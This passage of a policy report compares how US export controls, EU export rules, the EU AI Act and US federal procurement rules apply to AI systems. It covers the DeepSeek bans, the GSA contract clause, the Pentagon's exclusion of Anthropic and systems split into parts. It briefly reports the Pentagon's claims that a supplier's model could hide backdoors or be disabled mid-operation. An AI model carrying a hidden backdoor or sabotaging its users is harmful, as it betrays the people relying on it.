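Congress has since applied the idea to AI in section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The section requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, or by its backer High-Flyer, from its systems and devices. It also bars contractors from using this AI to perform defence contracts, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The contractor ban is narrower than the second part of section 889, since a contractor can apparently still use DeepSeek's models in unrelated commercial work. Several states have their own bans, including Texas, which banned DeepSeek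 from state-owned devices in January 2025.

Tracing a model to its maker is harder than tracing a router to its maker. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an American company can download a model, fine-tune it, rename it and run it in an American data centre. An agency that used this model would send no data to China, though the model could still have flaws or biases from its original training. DeepSeek has also published fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama models, for which most of the training was American and only the last stage was Chinese. A ban on a named developer works well for that developer's own app, but for adapted models it also needs a rule on how much work makes someone the developer.

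### Contract terms for language models

OMB's December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 is aimed specifically at language models. It carries out a July 2025 executive order that required agencies to buy only models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and the second is that it should be politically neutral unless the user asks for a particular viewpoint.

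M-26-04 tells agencies to put both principles into contracts for language models and to obtain basic documents from suppliers, including an acceptable use policy and a description of the model or system. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where practicable. Many federal suppliers are resellers or integrators that did not train the model, so they depend on its developer for much of this information.

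The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for use across the government, then spent most of 2026 writing a detailed contract clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general and used the same 2022 definition as M-25-22. Companies objected strongly, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The law firm PilieroMazza reports that the June draft applied only to language models that process government data and exempted AI embedded in common commercial products.

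According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final clause covers a product if a language model's functions are a "material feature" of it and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause specifically includes document and productivity tools, so a standard office suite with a built-in writing assistant could be excluded from M-25-22 and still come under the GSA clause. The clause does not apply to a contract if the agency neither requires nor uses the language model and the model does not process government data. An agency that does not want the assistant could presumably have it switched off.

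GSA issued the clause as a *class deviation*, a departure from its regulations that contracting officers can use before the agency completes formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or makes it a permanent regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. They must also tell the government within seven days of a material change that makes the model markedly more biased, less safe or less accurate. The government can suspend use of the model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's costs for removing the model are capped at 25 percent of the order.

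An integrator can configure a finished model, but it usually cannot retrain it or find out in detail how the developer trained it. GSA partly addresses this by passing duties to subcontractors, which it defines as suppliers that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach during the consultation, saying that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

Suppose an integrator builds a tool that answers questions about tax forms. If the tool sends each question to the model developer's servers, the developer handles government data and takes on duties under the clause. If the integrator instead runs a downloaded copy of the same model on its own servers, the developer never receives the data and seems to have no duties. The integrator remains responsible in both cases.

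Will also reports that contractors do not have to pass on the clause's requirements about foreign control to suppliers of models whose architecture, weights, code and training data are all public, or to suppliers of other open-source components. This exception does not cover models with only public weights, such as DeepSeek's, because the company has not published its training data. The distinction makes some sense, since an outsider can search a public data set for planted material but cannot easily find its effects in the weights.

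### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A dispute over the AI company Anthropic has tested whether the government can exclude a model because of its supplier's terms of use. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, largely through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms for this work permitted some intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon began asking in autumn 2025 for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

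On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not restrict the military beyond what the law requires. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation, and that a hostile supplier's "black box" could hide biases or backdoors. He also wrote that Anthropic had sought a role in approving operations, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that its existing terms clearly allowed.

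Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that it opposed mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. It said it could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

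Two federal courts reached different conclusions. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its models. The government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

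Lin's ruling concerned section 3252, a law that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers of information technology "purchased for inclusion" in a national security system if a loss of integrity in that technology could put the system at risk. The law does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally. Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers told the court a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The designation thus distinguished between a model inside the finished system and one that had only helped to build it. Hegseth's public announcement had not made this distinction, and Lin found that section 3252 gave him no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

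On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority considered the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority took seriously the possibility that an "overly constrained" model could shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found enough support for the view that integrating Claude into the Pentagon's systems was a security risk, whether the Pentagon or a contractor did it.

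On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably agree. For now, the designation under the 2018 act stands, but Lin's ruling struck down the designation under section 3252 and blocked the government-wide ban.

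The courts were applying different laws, so one designation could survive even if the other did not, but the judges also disagreed about the government's motives. The case shows why a buyer might want the power to exclude a component from its entire supply chain. If the Pentagon had only ended its own contracts with Anthropic, it could still have received Claude inside a contractor's product. But a company whose component is excluded this way can lose far more than one customer. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

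### The EU's model clauses

European public buyers can use voluntary model clauses for AI. A network of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025 to match the AI Act. One version covers high-risk systems, and a lighter one covers other AI systems that may still pose some risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The buyer and supplier describe the system and its intended purpose in an annex. In the high-risk version, the supplier promises to manage risks, check its data, provide documentation and make human oversight possible. The clauses don't cover matters such as price and liability, so the parties still have to agree on those.

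This approach starts with a particular system and use, so it doesn't depend, as the American one does, on whether a product is common. A hospital that buys an ordinary office suite could attach the lighter clauses if it planned to use the suite's AI assistant for patient letters. But the hospital would have to notice the assistant first, and a large software company might refuse special terms for a single hospital.

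### How much embedded AI goes uncounted?

Federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but these do not show how many products contain unlisted AI. The GAO found in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies it examined had incomplete or inaccurate entries. In 2025 it reported that the uses listed by 11 agencies had nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and neither figure separates embedded AI from other kinds. A single listed use can involve thousands of copies of a product, and an AI feature added by a software update may not be listed at all.

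The simplest way for an agency to learn whether a product contains AI is to ask the supplier. OMB's 2024 purchasing memorandum told agencies to consider requiring bidders to report any AI they planned to use, even when the agency had not asked for an AI system. The 2025 version tells agencies to decide whether a contract needs such a disclosure term, because suppliers increasingly use AI where the government does not expect it. Neither version requires disclosure in every contract.

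The order to stop using Anthropic's models showed why agencies need this information. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, GSA immediately suspended the models on its shared AI platform, where they were easy to find. Other agencies had to search more widely. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products from all their systems and networks.

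## What is covered when the same system is put through all four regimes?

No single sale of the police camera-search system would fall under all four bodies of law, so the comparison needs four sales of the same product:

- **US chip controls:** an American integrator ships the system to the national police of Indonesia.
- **EU surveillance-export rules:** a French integrator sells it to the same Indonesian police.
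- **EU AI Act:** the French integrator sells it to a police force in Belgium in 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun.
- **US federal purchasing rules:** the American integrator sells it through a GSA contract to the US Park Police, a federal force that patrols parks and monuments.

In every sale, the servers contain chips that exceed the American performance limits, the cameras contain no AI, and the foundation model runs on the police's own servers. The table first classifies each part as if the buyer had ordered it separately, then classifies the whole system.

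| Item | US chip controls | EU surveillance-export rules | EU AI Act | US federal purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Covered: the chips exceed the limits | Not covered: designed for general use | Not covered: neither an AI system nor a model | Not covered: no AI function of their own |
| Cameras | Not covered: no chip near the limits | Not covered: they film people and take no data from an information system | Not covered: no AI | Not covered as AI, but banned if a listed Chinese company made them |
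| Foundation model | Not covered: no entry names weights | Not covered: surveillance was not its main purpose | Covered by the model rules: it is general enough | Covered: AI is its primary function |
| Face-matching module | Not covered: no entry for it among the chip controls | Probably not: its maker also designed it for office doors | Depends on its intended purpose, if it is a complete AI system | Covered: AI is its primary function |
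| Whole system | Covered, but only because of the servers | Possibly: depends on the integrator's main design purpose | High-risk: it compares faces with a gallery | Covered: customised, with AI as a primary function |

"Covered" has a different consequence under each regime. The American exporter needs a licence, while the French exporter needs one only if the Indonesian police may intend to use the system for repression or serious abuses. The AI Act imposes duties on the provider, and the purchasing rules require extra review and contract terms.

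### Why some of the answers are surprising

Under the EU's export rules, the whole system may be covered even though none of its parts is, because the integrator is the only company in the chain that designed its product mainly to find people. The American chip controls apply to components rather than the whole system, so an integrator that shipped everything except the servers would not need a licence under them. Neither export regime clearly covers the face-matching module, which identifies the person.

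In July 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a control on face recognition systems particularly designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024). The National Law Review reports that the proposal has separate entries for systems and software, both under strict controls. The proposal would probably cover the integrator's system but not a module designed as much for office doors as for surveillance.

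The Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia and four other countries to the licence requirement in November 2026 because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that someone might pass the chips on to another country. The requirement has little to do with the police, since a hospital in Jakarta would need the same licence for the same server. But the integrator could probably use the exemption for companies with an American parent to send the servers to its own Jakarta subsidiary without a licence, subject to reporting requirements, and run the police's searches from there.

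Under the AI Act, the whole system is high-risk because it carries out remote biometric identification, which requires comparison with a reference database. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, that database can consist of one person, so police carry out remote biometric identification if they take a kidnapper's face from a witness's video and look for it in footage from other cameras along the escape route. The camera-search system could therefore remain high-risk even without its gallery of photographs. Police can, however, group the faces in crime-scene footage to work out who was where without using a high-risk system under the Act's entry on remote biometric identification, as long as they do not match the faces against an outside database. The distinction between grouping and searching is harder to apply to a system that holds recordings from a whole city than to footage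 of a single burglary.

Under Article 26(10) of the Act, the Belgian police will also need a judge or an administrative authority to authorise a targeted search of recordings for someone suspected or convicted of a crime. The Commission's draft excludes the initial identification of a potential suspect from this requirement. An officer could therefore use the system to identify a face from a robbery video without authorisation under this article, but would need authorisation to search recordings for where else that person had been.

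### Changing one fact at a time

The next table shows what happens to the answers for the whole system when one fact in the four sales changes.

| Change | US chip controls | EU surveillance-export rules | EU AI Act | US federal purchasing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The police buy only the cameras | No licence | Not covered | Not covered | Only the ban on certain manufacturers remains |
| The model has open weights | Same | Same | Still high-risk; the model's developer may have fewer duties | Same |
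| The model's developer hosts it at home | No licence if the remaining servers need no advanced chips | Same | Same | The developer takes on duties too |
| The police announce the scanning | Same | Weaker case for coverage | Same, unless people step up to a scanner | Same |
| The buyer is an intelligence agency | Same, or stricter in some countries | Same | Outside the Act if the use is only for national security | The general AI purchasing rules no longer apply |

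The cameras are easy to classify only because they contain no AI. If they came with face recognition, like the ones Dallas is buying, they could be an AI system in their own right.

Releasing the weights openly changes little. Article 2(12) of the AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the Act shows that the exclusion does not apply to high-risk systems or to systems covered by the bans or transparency rules. The integrator could publish its entire system free of charge and still be the provider of a high-risk system.

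Hosting the model has opposite effects in the two American regimes. If the model stays in Virginia and the servers in Indonesia only store footage and match faces, the integrator may be able to ship cheaper machines that need no licence. In the United States, hosting gives the model's developer duties under the GSA clause, because the developer then handles the Park Police's data. The AI Act applies in either case, because it covers providers outside the EU that sell there, and systems abroad whose output someone uses in the EU.

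Whether the surveillance is announced matters mainly for European exports. The Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024) explain that people under covert surveillance have no chance to avoid it or adjust their behaviour. Signs beside the cameras would give people that chance, which would strengthen the integrator's argument that the system falls outside the legal definition. They would not settle the matter, because the definition depends on what the integrator designed the product to do, and one customer's signs do not change the design.

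Signs alone make no difference under the AI Act, because the European Commission considers that people must actively take part in being identified, not just know about it. One of its examples is a fenced area in a city square during a major event, where the authorities check each visitor's face against a watchlist of terrorism suspects. Notices warn visitors in advance, and each visitor has to stand in a marked zone and face the scanner. The Commission counts this as active involvement, so the system is not high-risk under the biometric identification entry. A ceiling camera that checked people against the same list as they walked through a metro station would be high-risk, or illegal if the police used it live without meeting one of the exceptions.

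If the buyer is an intelligence agency, both domestic regimes largely cease to apply, but the export rules stay in force. American exporters may face an additional control if the customer is a military intelligence agency in certain countries. The EU's export guidelines also treat it as a warning sign if the buyer belongs to armed forces that have taken part in a conflict involving internal repression. If an American intelligence agency bought the system instead of the Park Police, OMB's general purchasing memorandum would not apply, but the ban on the listed camera makers still would, subject to waivers.

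### The AI Act's national security exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of organisation involved. The exclusion can therefore apply to a private contractor that searches footage for foreign spies, but not to an intelligence agency that investigates ordinary crimes.

According to the European Commission, a system that its integrator intends for both the police and an intelligence agency is high-risk, and the integrator has a provider's duties. The police have a deployer's duties, but the intelligence agency does not. If the integrator makes a version only for intelligence work outside law enforcement, the Act does not cover that version. If the agency later lends it to detectives, the Act applies to it, because the use is no longer exclusively for national security.

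The exclusion mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models, whereas the Act's research exclusions mention both. The developer of the foundation model therefore keeps its model duties if it sells the same model to other customers in the EU. It is less clear what would happen to a model that a developer trained for one intelligence agency and supplied to nobody else.

Article 2(4) separately excludes foreign authorities and international organisations that use AI under agreements on police or judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, provided they offer adequate safeguards for people's rights. An American agency that ran face searches for the Belgian police under such an agreement could be outside the Act, even though the Belgian police would act on the results.

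### Research and models that never leave the developer

The Act has two research exclusions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that trains a face-matching model to study why it makes mistakes can rely on this exclusion indefinitely. Article 2(8) excludes work done before release, including commercial development. The maker of the face-matching module can rely on it while the module is a prototype, but not for a trial with police on a real street.

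The Act's definitions do not deal clearly with models that stay inside the company that built them. A developer places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. "Putting into service" includes a company's own use in the EU, but that term applies only to AI systems. If a Californian developer gives a new model only to its own engineers for writing code and running experiments, then, as these definitions are worded, it has not placed the model on the market and has no model duties. If its Dublin office built a coding agent on the model, the agent would be an AI system in service in the EU, but probably not a high-risk one, since writing code is not a listed use.

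There is a good case for covering such models, because a thief can steal a model before it has any customers, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 happened during tests. The Commission's guidelines already cover some internal use, such as use that is essential to a service for others, but this reading draws on a non-binding recital. A practical objection is that a developer may train many experimental models that it soon abandons, and fully documenting each one would be a heavy burden.

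The Commission's reading is plausible for an internal model that checks every answer a public chatbot gives, because the service depends on it. It is less plausible for a model that only helps researchers write code. A large model that a developer never releases, but uses to train a smaller one to sell, falls between these cases. The safety duties might not apply to it unless the Commission treated it as essential to the service.

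### How hard is classification in practice?

The best-known figures on classification predate the final AI Act. In March 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that promotes AI in business, assessed more than 100 company systems against the drafts then under negotiation. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) rated 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, and found 40 percent unclear, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The study grouped the unclear cases under critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

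These percentages are now mainly of historical interest, because the final Act added exceptions for minor tasks and the Commission has since drafted many examples. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024), the first batch contained 106 systems, and the collection had grown to 641 by September 2024. A later study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, classified 628 German start-ups using legal expertise, language models and manual checks. It considered only the riskiest use at each company, so its results are not directly comparable with the 2023 percentages.

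Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how people in industry handle the final text. They built an online questionnaire that led users through the Act's categories and tested it with 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff. The researchers watched 11 of them classify real projects, and the other 67 worked alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine mentioned the question of whether another EU safety law required a third party to assess their product. People in the observed group also struggled with the terms "AI system" and "safety component", and often had trouble classifying systems that had many functions or were still in development.

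The study probably understates the problem, because its questionnaire supplied definitions and examples that the Act does not. It also focused on how people experienced the task rather than on whether their answers were right, and it left out general-purpose models. However, its data predate the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system.

One of the observed projects analysed video from trains to detect brawls, and such a system is difficult to classify. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page classifies a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" as a high-risk emotion recognition system, because the camera infers anger from the way a person moves. By contrast, merely observing that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition. A train system that detects punches presumably observes a physical event, but one that warns staff before the first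 punch may be inferring anger. A manufacturer could change the classification with a software update that makes the warning come a few seconds earlier.

### Which gaps are deliberate?

The four regimes have no reason to draw the line in the same place. A rule has a coverage gap only when it leaves out a case that its own purpose would include. The chip controls are meant to limit foreign access to computing power, and an ordinary street camera adds almost none, so leaving cameras out is not a gap in those controls.

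Legislators and officials chose several of these omissions openly. The AI Act leaves national security to the EU's member countries, and the purchasing memorandum leaves intelligence agencies to separate rules. The EU's export definition covers systems designed for "covert" surveillance, which leaves out those designed for open surveillance, such as scanning a protest in plain view. Legislators chose the word "covert" on purpose, but the omission is still a gap given the rule's aim of preventing repression.

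Other gaps seem to come from definitions that suited an earlier market. The American position on remote access dates from 2009, long before anyone trained large AI models in the cloud. The AI Act's definitions fit a company that builds and sells a product, but not a developer that keeps its most capable model for itself.

The rules also cover some cases where applying them does little to serve their purpose. The Jakarta hospital needs a licence for its server because officials cannot be sure where the chips will end up. Under the Commission's draft, a broadcaster's face recognition system for finding politicians in its own archive is high-risk, just as a police system is. The broadcaster's system is covered because the entry for biometric identification applies regardless of who is searching or why, which also makes the entry harder to evade.

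Tracking people by their clothes is harder to judge. The European Commission leaves it outside the biometric entry, even when police are following a fleeing suspect across cameras. The exclusion is deliberate in the sense that legislators chose biometric data as the trigger. But an officer could use such software to follow the woman in the green coat to her front door. The camera-search system remains high-risk because it also matches faces. A competitor without face matching could track people in much the same way and fall outside the biometric entry, though the Act's separate entry for profiling in criminal investigations might still apply.

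## Can a regulated system be split into parts that escape the rules?

Splitting a system can take it outside a rule, and doing so is often lawful. Nvidia broke no rule when it slowed the A100's links to make a chip it could sell in China, because the new chip fell outside the definition. A company that orders restricted chips in another firm's name hasn't changed the chips, only hidden who will use them. The hard cases arise when every part is genuinely outside the rule and someone later puts the parts together.

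*Decomposition* means dividing a regulated system, transaction or task into parts that each fall outside a rule. There are five kinds, which raise different questions about a rule's scope:

| What is divided | Legal question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Does the rule cover a set of parts that the buyer will assemble? | Cameras and search software sold separately |
| Its functions | Do several programs count as one system if they serve one decision? | A hiring tool made of a CV reader and a scorer |
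| The sellers or buyers | Whose knowledge and purpose count? | A designer orders chips that another company ends up using |
| The place where it runs | Does the rule follow the equipment, the operator or the person who receives the result? | A police force asks another agency to run a search |
| The changes to a model | Does each change count alone, or do they add up? | Several companies fine-tune a model in turn |

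Customs officials dealt with divided products long before AI. Under the international rules for classifying imports, a bicycle that arrives in pieces counts as a bicycle, provided the pieces arrive together. If the frame comes from one supplier in March and the wheels from another in April, officials classify each shipment as bicycle parts. The components of an AI system also usually arrive separately, and some are downloaded.

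Changes to a model are harder to add up. Suppose three companies fine-tune the same model in turn, each using 20 percent of the original training compute. None reaches the one-third share that would normally make it the provider of a new model under the EU AI Act, though together they have added 60 percent. An authority could reasonably treat the three rounds as a single modification if one company did them all, but could not easily do so if the three companies were unconnected. A similar question arises when a high-risk system receives many small updates. The Commission plans guidelines on when a modification to a system is substantial, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

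### The draft rule on combined systems

Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Neither this entry nor Article 6, which governs classification, has a rule for several programs that do these tasks together.

Under the European Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines, several AI systems count as a single system if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A module that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption inside the combination. The same applies to AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

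Procedural or preparatory functions can stay outside the high-risk rules if they are genuinely separable from the high-risk system and do not shape or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of an individual case. So can an AI function that a company puts into service independently and that contributes nothing to the high-risk purpose.

Law firms have read this to mean that splitting a system into parts does not exempt it from the rules. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) concludes that companies cannot use modular design or agents to avoid high-risk classification. A Pinsent Masons commentary holds that the draft effectively prevents "artificial segmentation". This reading seems right for a company that designs one hiring product and sells it as three.

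The legal basis is less secure, because the guidelines are not binding and the Act has no general ban on splitting. EU legislators did include such a ban in the Digital Markets Act, their 2022 law on large online platforms, which expressly forbids a company to divide its services to stay below the law's thresholds. A provider could argue that the Commission cannot add a similar ban to the AI Act through guidelines. The Commission could reply that it is not adding one, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, and three programs sold together for ranking applicants were always one system. This reply is persuasive when one company designed the programs to work together, but much less so when a customer happened to connect them.

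### A hiring tool in three parts

Suppose a company sells a hiring tool made of three programs. A parser reads CVs and puts names, dates and degrees into a table. A scorer gives each applicant a mark out of 100, and a summarizer writes a paragraph about each of the ten highest-scoring applicants.

Taken alone, the parser would probably be exempt. The European Commission gives the example of a system that organises information from CVs in an internal database for recruiters to search. The scorer is high-risk and cannot be exempted because it profiles people. The summary writer may be outside the entry if it only repeats each person's employment history unaltered, but it is evaluating applicants if it describes one as a safe choice and another as overqualified.

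Under the draft rule, the three programs form one high-risk system, which includes the parser because its table determines the scores. Suppose the scorer awards ten points for each year of experience, and the recruiter reads only applications that score at least 70. The parser misreads the two-column CV of an applicant with seven years' experience and drops a two-year job. Although the parser makes no judgement about the applicant, its error lowers the score from 70 to 50, so the recruiter doesn't read the application. The scorer works correctly on the data it receives, so an authority that tested only the scorer would not find the fault.

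If the package also contained a program for scheduling interviews, that program could remain exempt. It only finds times for people the recruiter has already chosen, so it feeds nothing into the ranking. A program that thanks applicants by name could also remain exempt for the same reason.

The company might try removing the scorer and letting recruiters search the parser's table themselves. The draft's examples are hard to reconcile on this point. The searchable CV database is exempt, but a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist from CV databases and professional websites is high-risk. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for bookkeepers with five years' experience also gets a list of matching candidates. The Commission may think the shortlisting tool plays a larger part in choosing candidates, but a provider could have trouble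 telling when search results become a shortlist.

Moving the judgement to an earlier stage does not avoid the rules either. The Commission would exempt a program that turns a human recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description. If the program decides which qualifications are necessary, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who can get the job.

Whether a system is high-risk can also depend on who controls it. An AI system that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies by how well they suit her is outside the recruitment entry if only she receives the recommendations. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, even if it matches them in the same way. The difference makes sense because a jobseeker using her own tool can ignore a bad suggestion and look at the other vacancies, whereas the agency's caseworkers may never show her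 those vacancies.

### Who is the provider when the employer connects the parts?

Suppose three unrelated firms sell the parser, the scorer and the summary writer, and an employer connects them. The employer has built a new system for its own use, so it is most likely both the provider and the deployer of that system. The scorer's maker is also a provider of a high-risk system if it sold the scorer as a complete product for ranking applicants, regardless of what the employer adds to it.

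The parser maker's position is less certain. According to the European Commission, a provider must assess a system's intended use before placing it on the market. The maker may know nothing about the employer's scorer at that point. If the maker's instructions explain how to connect the parser to applicant-ranking software, the combination is arguably part of the parser's intended purpose. If the maker sold a plain file converter, the employer's later decision to combine it with a scorer should not make the maker the provider of a high-risk system. The maker could still owe the employer information under Article 25(4), the rule on agreements with suppliers.

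The draft does not specify who is responsible for a combination that none of the suppliers planned, so this may remain unclear until the Commission issues its guidelines on Article 25. If a consultant connects the programs on the employer's behalf, the employer probably remains the provider, because the system goes into service under the employer's name. If the consultant then sells the same combination to other employers under its own brand, the consultant is the provider of that product.

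A small employer could avoid becoming a provider by buying a finished product from one company, so the draft rule may favour large vendors over specialists whose products customers combine.

The rule is weakest when only a person connects the programs. A personnel officer might copy the parser's table into a general chatbot, ask for an opinion on each applicant, and paste the answers into a report. If the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded hiring, there may be no high-risk system on sale. It is then unclear whether the employer becomes a provider, as with the office assistant. But clear exclusions may be uncommon. DLA Piper notes that many providers of general-purpose AI explicitly market it for recruitment and other personnel work.

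### The TSMC chips found in a Huawei processor

A dispute over the Chinese chip designer Sophgo shows how a supplier can lose track of a component. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a *die*, the piece of silicon that does the computing, made by TSMC. The United States has restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since September 2020.

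According to people who spoke to Reuters, TSMC notified the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, whose order matched the die in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a report to prove it. In January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on the Entity List, which names companies that need a licence to receive items subject to US export rules.

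The physical evidence shows where the die came from and where it ended up, but not how it got there or who knew. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and that the penalty could reach $1 billion or more, though a possible penalty does not mean TSMC was found to have broken the law. In the same report, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design, most of which probably went to Huawei.

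Two controls were relevant. The restriction on Huawei depends on who the user is, which TSMC could not tell from the design, while the performance limits depend on the chip itself. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made a chip with this AI design for any company based in China. If he is right, TSMC could have found the problem without knowing about Huawei.

A contract factory may make only one die of a processor that another company will assemble. The American rule of January 2025 for such factories therefore counted the transistors in the whole final package. Chips were presumed to be restricted, but one way to overcome the presumption was to have a trusted factory or packaging company confirm that the package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors. Under this test, a designer gains nothing by splitting a processor into several dies that end up in the same package. Performance density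 serves a similar purpose when the smaller chips stay separate.

### Police who asked other agencies to search

The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had got other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them after their cities banned the technology. Department records showed that San Francisco police had asked for at least five searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. A spokesman acknowledged that the requests broke the city's ordinance and said the department had not authorised them. In Austin, records showed that officers had received results from police in a neighbouring town at least 13 times since the 2020 ban.

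San Francisco's ordinance explicitly covers this case. It bans the technology itself and also forbids city departments to obtain or use information that comes from it. It makes an exception for information a department receives by accident, but not for information the department asked for. The five requests therefore violated the ordinance and did not expose a gap in its coverage. If the city had only banned its departments from buying and running the software, the same requests would have been lawful. The difficulty was enforcement, because a request to a colleague in another agency can be as simple as an email and leaves no purchase for the city to review.

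The EU AI Act also addresses outsourcing. Its ban on live face recognition applies to law enforcement work that others do on the authorities' behalf, and several of the high-risk entries for public authorities have similar wording. The European Commission explains that a private company acts on an authority's behalf if the authority has delegated the activity to it or requested its help in a specific case, but not if the company acts voluntarily or to meet its own legal duties. For example, an accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it is outside the law enforcement entries.

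The explanation is unclear about companies that regularly help the police without being asked. Suppose a shopping centre analyses visitors' movements and sends the police a list of likely thieves every Monday. If the police requested the first list and kept accepting the rest, a court might find that the centre was acting on their behalf. If the centre started on its own, it could probably say that it was protecting its own shops. If the centre used face matching, that would be high-risk in either case.

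Hosting a system abroad raises a similar question about whether it escapes the rules. Like San Francisco's ordinance, the AI Act covers a person's use of a system's output, even if the system runs elsewhere, whereas American export controls mostly cover the equipment.

### Comparing the remedies

Legislators have five main ways to deal with decomposition, and each needs information that somebody may not have:

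| Remedy | Information it needs | Whom it can wrongly catch |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the whole system | How the parts work together, and who planned the combination | A parser's maker whose customer connects it to a scorer |
| Counting contents | A complete parts list, with each part's performance, value or maker | A hospital whose server contains one controlled chip |
| Catch-all controls | The buyer's identity and intended use | A civilian buyer with a suspicious address or owner |
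| Duties to know the customer | Ownership, final users and sometimes actual use | A new chip designer with no track record |
| Rules against circumvention | Evidence of intent, or of an effect with no good reason | A company that divided its product for engineering reasons |

Judging the whole system works best when one company planned it, because that company's design documents and sales material show how the parts fit together. It works poorly when a buyer assembles parts from unrelated sellers, unless the rule also applies to the buyer, as San Francisco's approval process does.

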